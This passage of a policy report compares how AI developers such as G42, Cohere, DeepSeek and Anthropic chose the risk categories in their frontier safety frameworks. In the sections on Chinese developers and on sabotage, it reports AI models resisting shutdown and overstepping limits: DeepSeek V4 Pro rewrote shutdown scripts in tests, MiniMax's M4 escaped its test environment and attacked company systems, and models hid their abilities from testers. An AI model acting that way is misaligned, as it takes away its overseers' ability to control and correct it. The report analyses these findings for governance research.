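Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, gave a similar explanation in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026). He said the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to designing services that combine models for tens of millions of people.

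These are good reasons to assess services, since a shopping agent could waste a user's money in ways that no test of the underlying model would reveal. They are weaker reasons to stop naming the dangers of individual models, because a service built from several models can still give a user dangerous help from any one of them. Naver did not argue that outside suppliers test their own models for weapons risks or that its own models are too weak to pose any, and it cited no test results.

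The new framework may be easier to put into practice. Naver now has a centre that works only on AI safety, and Lee reported that the company had already applied its new review process to a service called AI Tab, from design to launch. The 2024 framework had no comparable example of an assessment for loss of control. Naver seems to have replaced an ambitious list, which it had no evident way to test, with a modest one that its product teams can use. That is a reasonable choice for a company running consumer services, but it leaves outsiders with no sign that Naver is checking whether its models could help with weapons.

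### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on the company's own devices. In a footnote to an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025) described Samsung's and IBM's frameworks as similar to the twelve frameworks it compared and as written in response to the Seoul commitments.

A model that runs on a phone has to be far smaller than one that runs in a data centre, so it is unlikely to match the most advanced models, the only ones the pledge strictly covers. Phone models do raise their own safety problem, because Samsung can't filter dangerous requests on its servers if the phone does all the processing, and it would find it hard to withdraw a model from phones it has already sold. But a framework with this scope gives little evidence of whether the standard categories spread to Samsung. It shows that the company wanted something to publish and chose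 a subject close to its products.

### G42 and its advisers

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, is the clearest example outside the United States of a company that wrote a framework because of the pledge. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), G42's teams began working "intensively" on the framework with SaferAI and METR after the Seoul summit, and presented it in Paris in February 2025.

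G42's framework has thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it helps someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, or if it makes it easier to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage, whether or not the targets are secured. Because it includes attacks on unsecured targets, this threshold is stricter in one respect than OpenAI's High level, part of which requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

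G42 has described its list inconsistently. It claimed in the press release for the framework, and again in its report that October, to have thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "autonomous decision-making risks". But the framework has no threshold for autonomy, which G42 lists on its website only as a possible addition.

For each danger, G42 matches a model's capabilities to one of four levels of deployment safeguards and one of four levels of security. The lowest deployment level requires only basic safeguards. The second adds real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts, the third adds red-teaming and a phased release, and the fourth is for "high-stakes models". The lowest security level allows G42 to release a model as open source. The second should make it highly unlikely that a malicious group could obtain the weights.

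G42's top two security levels are hard to tell apart. In the passages METR reproduces, both require protection against concerted, state-supported attempts to steal a model's weights. The main difference is that the lower level also mentions algorithmic secrets. G42 also scheduled part of its work on "capability definitions" for the first six months of the rollout, so it seems to have published its thresholds before it had finished defining them.

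Finance Middle East, a business news site, reported that G42 had a leaderboard that tests models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This is some evidence that G42 did not copy its categories just for show, although the evaluations it chose to highlight in October 2025 were mostly of clinical models, Arabic text and energy systems.

#### Did the categories come from METR?

G42's wording shares several features with METR's template for developers behind the frontier. Both refer to "hazardous" capabilities and list help for people with little expertise alongside help towards more destructive weapons. Both also state that biological design tools, which are AI models built specifically for biology, need further measures.

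G42's pairing of a non-expert with an expert is weak evidence of copying. The Frontier Model Forum found that published biological thresholds are slight variations on one another, and Magic's July 2024 policy already covered a non-expert making a pandemic agent and an expert making a new one. G42's reference to biological design tools is better evidence, since fewer companies mention them. But G42 has a health affiliate, M42, and might have decided to include them on its own.

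Even a word-for-word match would not prove that METR chose the categories. METR could have helped G42 express a choice the company had already made. METR could also have taken the wording from G42, because its surviving template dates from December 2024 or later, when the two may already have been working together. The G42 press release credits METR and SaferAI with helping to shape the company's governance and risk mitigation, which is different from choosing its list of dangers.

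G42 left out two categories that the METR template covers, chemical weapons and automated AI R&D. It also uses general levels, whereas the template sets separate requirements for each danger. On biology, G42's list is closer to Google DeepMind's first framework, which covered biosecurity but not chemical weapons. G42 had two outside advisers but did not copy METR's template. It very probably knew about automated AI R&D from METR and decided it didn't need the category, at least not yet.

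### The Technology Innovation Institute and Mistral AI

The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, is also in Abu Dhabi, and the emirate's government funds it. It signed the pledge on the same day as G42 but is one of the eight signatories without a framework.

The two Emirati signatories had the same home government and the same deadline, but only G42 published a framework. If the government had wanted the pledge kept, it could presumably have got the other signatory, a research institute it funds, to publish one too. The pressure on G42 more likely came from its foreign ties. G42 works closely with foreign partners and founded a research institute on responsible AI with Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university, so it has more to gain from a framework that Americans and Europeans recognise. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two organisations.

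Mistral AI also has no public framework and missed the Paris summit deadline for publishing one. It has since signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess their most capable models for risks from CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mistral may therefore be using the standard categories in documents it sends to EU regulators. This would go beyond its Seoul commitments in one respect, because regulators can enforce the underlying law, but it would not fulfil the promise to publish.

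### Cohere's case against the standard list

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models to businesses and governments. Unlike Mistral, it published a framework, and unlike Naver, it explained why it left out the standard dangers. Cohere (2025) described other developers' thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous research, self-replication and help with weapons, but chose a different approach. In a post on 11 February 2025, the company wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks".

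Cohere's main objection was that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause real harm often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen, or well-developed methods for measuring it. In biology, for example, Cohere argued that existing research looked at access to information and ignored the other steps an attacker would have to complete. It said this research also did not systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

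Cohere also argued that risk depends on where a model is used. A bank that runs a model on its own servers controls who can use it and how, while a public chatbot is open to anyone. Cohere therefore rated each harm by its likelihood and severity in a business setting.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
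| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

This list suits Cohere's customers, who may break the law if a model helps them discriminate against job applicants. It also led Cohere to consider a harm that safety filters can cause, which a framework concerned only with catastrophe would miss. If a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones, it puts some applicants at a disadvantage.

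Cohere's objection about biology was reasonable in February 2025, and part of it still is, because there is still little evidence about the practical steps of an attack. Its complaint about comparisons is weaker now that Anthropic has run small uplift trials. The evidence on cyberattacks has changed more, since the best models can now complete a whole simulated attack on a corporate network. Cohere said it would focus on risks that are "known, measured, or observable", so severe cyberattacks now belong on its list, at least if its own models come close to those abilities. METR's index showed no update to Cohere's framework by December 2025.

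Cohere's table also weakens its case. It includes child sexual abuse material because the harm would be so severe, even though Cohere considers it unlikely in a business setting. Help with a biological weapon would presumably get similar ratings. Cohere could reply that people demonstrably use AI to make abuse material, whereas nobody has shown that a model enabled a biological attack. Its disagreement with Anthropic or OpenAI would then be about whether a company should wait for such a case. Waiting works well for biased CV summaries, where a company can find and correct the error, but badly for a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens.

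Cohere's argument from context also has limits. When a customer runs a model privately, Cohere can't see how people use it and relies on the customer to watch for misuse. Cohere has also released the weights of some models for research, and anyone who downloads them is outside the business setting that the ratings depend on.

The weakest part of the framework is Cohere's test for releasing a model, which it calls its "bright line". A model is ready if evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. A new model that is as unbiased and secure as the last one would pass even if it could plan a network intrusion that its predecessor could not, because a new ability is not a regression. Small declines could also add up. If each of five successive versions did one percentage point worse on a safety test, and Cohere judged each drop insignificant, all five would pass even though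 the fifth was five points worse than the original. Signatories pledged to define a level at which risk becomes intolerable, and a comparison with the previous model does not provide one.

Cohere's choice of reviewers may help explain why its list differs. It thanked researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on civil rights and the social effects of technology. G42 and Amazon thanked METR, which tests for catastrophic risks. Companies that answered the same pledge with help from different experts produced different lists, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional networks would predict. But Cohere probably chose reviewers who shared its interests, since its chief executive had listed much the same concerns on the day it signed, nine months before its framework appeared.

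### Who still tracks the standard categories?

Of the six companies, only G42 has a current public framework that sets thresholds for any of the standard dangers, and it covers two, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Naver named biochemical weapons and loss of control for two years but now names neither, which lowers the number of frameworks covering chemical or biological weapons from eleven to ten. Cohere's entry for malware overlaps with the cyber category but has no capability threshold. Mistral may assess all the standard dangers privately under the EU code. None of the six has published a threshold for automated AI R&D, which would be the clearest sign of borrowing from the leading American developers.

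## How far did Chinese developers adopt the same categories?

By September 2026 none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a safety framework, and none appears to have done so since. The standard risk categories still reached China, mainly through a government standards committee, a research laboratory in Shanghai and an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. In December 2026 DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul Commitments, published a policy that covers most of these categories.

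### The three signatories

Zhipu, which now also calls itself Z.ai, signed in May 2024 and has had the longest to keep its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists no framework for the company. Its reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Zhipu promised in the Seoul pledge to set its own thresholds, though the pledge also asks companies to take input from their home governments.

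Alibaba Cloud offers a rough comparison with Zhipu, since it develops similar models but did not sign at Seoul. The Institute gave both companies a D- for their safety frameworks and almost the same overall score, 0.88 for Zhipu and 0.87 for Alibaba. It said in the same words that both ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Zhipu was more open and was the only Chinese company to answer the Institute's survey. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, but nothing in the grades suggests that signing changed how Zhipu manages severe risks.

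Zhipu has since acted on one of the standard dangers without a framework. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, 2026). A month later the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. It had compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' report on GLM-5.3 (2026). Zhipu also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But it has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell what level of ability caused the delay or what would have to change before it ended.

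MiniMax did something similar with its M4 model in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that MiniMax had removed some capabilities from the public version and would offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions. In the company's own tests, M4 broke published cryptographic schemes with no previously known breaks and found serious flaws in widely used software. It also combined several vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's systems, which the company then strengthened.

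A framework with a cyber threshold would have required much the same response. But MiniMax seems to have decided what to do after it saw the results, so it could decide differently next time without breaking any published rule.

Ma names MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI as companies that have tightened their releases, but does not mention 01.AI. 01.AI could perhaps argue that it no longer has any models advanced enough for the pledge to cover.

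### A Chinese version of the pledge

Many more Chinese developers signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. The seventeen signatories included Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, organised the pledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models for safety before releasing them, to keep testing them afterwards with red-teaming and alignment checks, and to set up a way of managing vulnerabilities.

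Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul pledge. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and can't do, and build internal structures for security. Both also cover basic research on risks and the use of AI on global problems. Some of the language is identical. Singer concluded that there were "good reasons to believe" Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese commitments.

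He also had some circumstantial evidence. The organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, so some of them already knew of the idea. He also saw a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an international effort before joining it. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

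Singer is probably right about the document, although identical wording can also come from a shared earlier source. Most of the overlap he describes is with the opening section of the Seoul pledge, where companies affirm existing good practices. Several of those practices, such as red-teaming, were already in the White House commitments of July 2023, so a Chinese drafter could have worked from either text or both. The dates and the focus on frontier models make Seoul the more likely source.

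The Seoul text itself names no risk categories, so Chinese developers could not have copied any from it. Its promise to set thresholds was the part most likely to lead companies to name dangers, and this was the main thing the Chinese drafters left out. The Chinese text has no red lines and no steps to take if a model crosses one. It has more detail than the Seoul pledge on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it has a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects.

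Singer suggested that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to move past its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Another possible reason is that Chinese regulators already control the release of models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that set its own level of intolerable risk would be doing part of the regulator's job. But the assessment mostly covers issues such as "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability, so it does not replace a threshold for biological weapons.

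Chinese companies also had a stronger reason to sign than the Seoul signatories did. Singer noted that an earlier pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expected this to happen again might sign because it wanted to influence the later law or adapt to it early, rather than because of peer pressure.

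The organisers updated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and five companies that had not signed the first version joined. In the new text, the organisers ask signatories to strengthen their assessment of the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as "a possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, which seems about right, since "frontier fields" could mean virology but could also mean robotics or finance. The new wording covers only abuse by people, so it leaves out loss of control. By July 2025 so many other lists of severe risks were in circulation that nothing in the wording points to Seoul in particular.

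### The government's list

The Chinese government had its own list of AI risks three months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have been its source. In February 2024 TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released a draft standard for generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the committee told developers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI systems that replicate themselves, write malware, or make biological or chemical weapons. The list includes the main dangers in the early American frameworks except automated AI R&D.

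TC260 might have drawn on earlier work outside China for its list, or on the research behind that work. The White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI were already public, and Chinese officials had attended the Bletchley summit.

TC260 dropped these dangers from the version of the standard it issued in April 2025. That version covers 31 risks related to content, discrimination, fair competition, individual rights and reliability. Its detailed requirements for Chinese developers therefore concentrate on what a model says to ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues recommended adding tests for catastrophic risks to the standard.

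A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers the severe risks, including the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and the loss of human control. TC260 and China's national cyber emergency centre published this voluntary guidance in September 2024. They revised it a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

Some of the wording in the revision is unlike anything in the company frameworks. One passage concerns "loss of control" over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The American companies do not list missiles, so TC260 may have taken this grouping from arms control rather than AI safety. "Loss of control" here means that a model absorbs dangerous knowledge during training and nobody can control who gets it, which American companies would call misuse. Elsewhere TC260 does use the phrase for AI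 systems that escape human direction, so searching for it would exaggerate how much the Chinese and American lists overlap.

Chinese accounts trace the framework to domestic policy. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, tied the first version closely to the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. This is weak evidence against foreign influence. Singer pointed out that a governance idea in China needs traceable Chinese origins to remain legitimate, so officials would have a reason to cite the Initiative even if they had drawn on Anthropic's policy.

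The leadership's actions at the time are better evidence of a domestic push. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. At a Politburo study session in April, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260 then strengthened its language on loss of control that September. Domestic politics explains the timing of the revision well, but not why officials settled on much the same dangers as companies in California.

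That is probably partly because Chinese groups were reading the same documents as foreign developers. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that had announced the December 2024 commitments, reported on tests of fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code, which is close to uplift for novices. The report also refers to the risk assessment frameworks of the EU, the UK and major AI developers, so at least one influential group in Beijing was reading the foreign documents directly.

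TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes further. It adds a section on autonomous cyberattacks, in which an AI agent decides on its own to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. It also describes models that rewrite shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from testers or break out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves and that people might lose the ability to predict or control the process. This warning is the closest a Chinese government text has come to the American category of automated AI R&D.

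Version 3.0 is still only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), said regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that following it could earn a company its users' trust. If regulators use it that way, Chinese developers will have a stronger reason to adopt these categories than the Seoul pledge gave them.

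### Red lines from Shanghai

Researchers, rather than the government, proposed thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers to adopt. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before continuing. Red lines mark unacceptable risk, and a model that crosses one may face limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues describe detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

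In biology, for instance, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer would predict a model's abilities before training, test it before release and keep monitoring it after release. The suggested tests include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions that researchers outside China published in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, co-wrote WMDP-Bio with many others. A Chinese laboratory that uses these tests will tend to look for the dangers their designers had in mind, whether or not it has read any company's framework.

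The evidence for a connection with Seoul is stronger for the Shanghai document than for any other Chinese text. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke at the summit and called for an international consensus on red lines, which he described as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community", according to Concordia AI's transcript. The companies' pledge also describes risks beyond their thresholds as "intolerable". Fourteen months later, the laboratory's report on applying the framework, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), defined red lines as "intolerable thresholds".

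In the same speech, though, Tse based his argument on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of research by scientists from many countries. He was already working on the problem when he came to Seoul. He may have picked up some wording at the summit, and perhaps some contacts, but he is unlikely to have taken his list of dangers from it.

The laboratory's choice of tests also suggests that it worked from research. It tested models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI R&D, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Most of the American companies have shorter lists. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory repeated some of the tests on newer models in February 2026 and again included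 AI R&D. Because the laboratory specializes in AI risk, it could have learned about the danger of AI R&D from many sources, so its inclusion is weaker evidence of borrowing than it would be for a small company.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, wrote a commentary on TC260's revised framework for the website of China's internet regulator, according to China Daily (2025). He called the framework's emphasis on human control a "major leap". With so few specialists involved, it is hard to say whether the researchers influenced the officials or the other way round.

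For more than a year, few companies publicly followed the Shanghai model. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published any risk evaluation results. Another study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the American practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically.

### DeepSeek's tests and its policy

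In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. The report relied on a single unnamed source, which is weak evidence that the tests took place, and DeepSeek did not publish any results. If the report was accurate, DeepSeek was tracking two standard risks that its public commitments did not mention, and other Chinese developers may have been doing the same. Counts of published frameworks would then understate how far the categories had spread within companies.

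Better evidence arrived in November 2026 with Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment, with the fee agreed in advance, and had no say in the tests or the conclusions. Concordia AI found that the model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests it did better than the human experts used for comparison. In tests without external safeguards it rewrote a shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, against 12% with safeguards. (The model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so the figures may not reflect what it would do in ordinary use.)

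About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication and self-improvement. These match Concordia AI's five test areas, except that DeepSeek combines chemistry and biology. The table compares DeepSeek's list with others it could have used.

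| Document | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological weapons | Manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in several parts | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, within CBRN | Yes | Yes | Not a separate category |
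| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, within CBRN | Exploratory | Exploratory | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |

Manipulation is the most informative category for tracing the policy's sources, because only two of the twelve frameworks from Seoul signatories mention it. A company copying OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon would have left it out and given automated AI R&D its own heading. The policy most closely matches the EU code, which has the same four groups and also calls them systemic risks. Its most direct link, though, is to Concordia AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to the red lines in version 2.0 of the framework Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai laboratory.

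Concordia AI seems to play a similar role in China to METR's in the United States. It helped write a model framework and tested a company's product against similar categories, and the company then used Concordia's red lines. It also follows European rules closely, since the EU's AI Office chose it in 2026 as one of twenty organisations for a workshop on outside testing. Any influence the Seoul commitments had on DeepSeek probably came through groups like Concordia, and by then it had mixed with several other influences.

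DeepSeek's thresholds are less familiar than its categories. For each of the four dangers, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through their developers' own services.

- At level L1 the model is weaker than the best downloadable model, and DeepSeek can release its weights under standard procedures.
- At L2 it matches or beats the best downloadable model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then analyse how close it is to the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
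- At L3 it matches or beats the leading closed models, and DeepSeek releases the weights only if it can document a margin of safety below the red lines.

DeepSeek's rules suit a company that publishes its model weights. The safeguards on its servers don't protect copies that other people run, so DeepSeek leaves them out when it tests any model it plans to release. It can also approve a model for its own service but withhold the weights. Zhipu and MiniMax have each held something back from a public release, but neither has published a rule this specific.

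L1 is the weak point because it depends entirely on what other developers have released. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 70 out of 100 on a test of how much it can help someone work with pathogens. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L1. If a rival then releases a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's next model can score 85 and still be L1, although it is much more dangerous than the last one. The least careful developer can lower the standard for the others, as with the American companies' clauses about rivals, but here nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

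Concordia AI judged DeepSeek's current model, V4 Pro 0813, less capable than the best downloadable models in all five areas, so it would probably count as L1 in each under the new rules, despite what it did to the shutdown scripts. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* that the company distinguishes a model able to deceive from one inclined to do so. But DeepSeek's levels depend on ability, so a fairly weak model with a strong tendency to resist shutdown would not need the ethics committee's approval.

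## Did companies learn from evidence which risks to include?

A company that chose its risk categories because of evidence would explain the choice in its framework, revise the list when test results changed, and have little reason to keep quiet about the revisions. There are some signs of such learning, most clearly in biology and in Anthropic's decision to track sabotage by its own models. But most companies give weak reasons for their lists, and Anthropic stopped listing cyberattacks in February 2026, shortly before AI models became much better at hacking.

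### The reasons companies give

Paragraph II of the pledge asks companies to explain how they chose their thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on this, among other things, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers work for SaferAI, the French non-profit that advised G42. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

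Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores on risk identification ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. This dimension covers how a company selects known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. The table compares these scores with how many of five dangers each company had a threshold for in METR's December 2025 comparison. The five are chemical or biological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI R&D, other forms of loss of control, and manipulation.

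| Company | Dangers with a threshold (of five) | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 2 | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 2 | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 2 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 4 | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 4 | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 0 | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0 | 7% | 8% |

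Companies with longer lists did not give better reasons for them. The five companies with thresholds for at least three dangers average 17% on risk identification, while the four with thresholds for two average 22%. Microsoft, with thresholds for four, scores 7%. Emulation would produce roughly this pattern, because a company can copy a heading and a threshold without doing the analysis behind them. But twelve companies are too few to show much, and the score covers more than the reasons for the list.

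Most companies do not explain why they chose some risks and left out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting their exclusions. The low score seems harsh on Cohere, which argued openly against tracking self-replication and several weapons risks. OpenAI and Meta did publish criteria for including a risk. They look for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. But Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explained why the risks it excluded do not meet these criteria.

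Meta's framework gives one of the fuller justifications. It starts from an outcome Meta wants to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta then describes how the system could do this by entering the network, finding sensitive data and moving between machines, for much less than criminals charge for such services. Finally, it names an ability that would make the attack possible, such as reliably solving complex hacking exercises at the level of a professional. This explains why Meta tests for that ability, but Meta doesn't say how likely it thinks the attack is, or what evidence made it choose a professional's level over a good student's.

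None of the twelve companies states the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or documents how it decided what to tolerate. Eight score 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for risk. Companies also score between 0% and 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. They would presumably plan to look for new risks if they expected to learn which ones matter.

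The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. The researchers also ignored system cards, in which companies publish test results for individual models, so a company gets no credit for good evidence about a category if it published that evidence only there. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third.

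### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their lists in opposite directions within five months. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but dropped it in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion outside its framework, by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It said the category built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

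The companies' criteria explain their different decisions about persuasion better than new evidence does, because strong evidence should have moved both in the same direction. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers only harms that are sudden or impossible to remedy, and propaganda usually does its damage slowly enough for a company to notice and respond. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could add to expected harm "at severe scale", which a slow harm can also do. Two companies could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether manipulation belongs in a framework.

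Google DeepMind's decision looks more like learning, since its research came before the category. But the company called the new threshold exploratory. The EU's Code of Practice had also named harmful manipulation two months earlier, so research was not the only possible reason for the change.

OpenAI also kept a second list of dangers it continues to study, though they do not yet meet its criteria. These include autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. Such a list gives a company an orderly way to add a category once there is evidence for it.

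### Replication, sabotage and AI research

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other developer, and its reasons are easier to follow because it publishes a changelog. In October 2024 it downgraded autonomous replication, one of its original concerns, from a threshold that would automatically have required stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that only requires further tests. Anthropic explained at the time, in a note included in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it had set the threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats, and had since decided that replication at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards.

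This is a fairly good example of learning, because Anthropic loosened a rule after more thought and openly said it had changed its mind. However, it cited a better understanding of the threat rather than a particular test result. It also added a threshold for AI R&D in the same update, arguing that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks.

The evidence that companies learned is stronger for sabotage, where a model misuses its access inside an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research. While testing Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that the models had reached its lower threshold for AI R&D, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Because it did not want to rely on such subjective judgements alone, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable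 than Opus 4.5, and published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic made sabotage a risk category in version 3.0 of its policy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's reasons for tracking sabotage. Anthropic believed that sabotage could do nearly as much damage as its other main concerns, and that it would become highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with little human oversight. The company also wanted early experience with problems it expected to get worse. Difficult test results had led Anthropic to study sabotage and then to give it a separate place in its framework.

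Version 3.0 also removed the lower threshold for AI R&D, which Anthropic had been struggling to show its models had not crossed. Williams and Freund of GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold and only recommends a similar case to the industry as a whole. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that demanding requirements had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. That may well be true, but a company could use the same argument to remove any threshold just as its models approach it.

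xAI's revisions are harder to reconcile with learning from evidence. Its draft framework from February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. The timing does not prove that the results caused the removal, and a company may reasonably change a draft. But xAI did not publish an explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found a flaw in the thresholds. Naver also cited no test results when it dropped loss of control and biochemical weapons as risk categories in 2026.

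In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects more of this. He thinks a leading developer will rewrite a threshold or find another way round it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If a model seems dangerous without crossing a threshold, he expects the developer to act as though it had. A company that behaves like this is responding to evidence, and may make better decisions than one that follows its rules literally. But outsiders have to trust its judgement, which if-then commitments were supposed to make less necessary.

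### Why does Anthropic have no cyber threshold?

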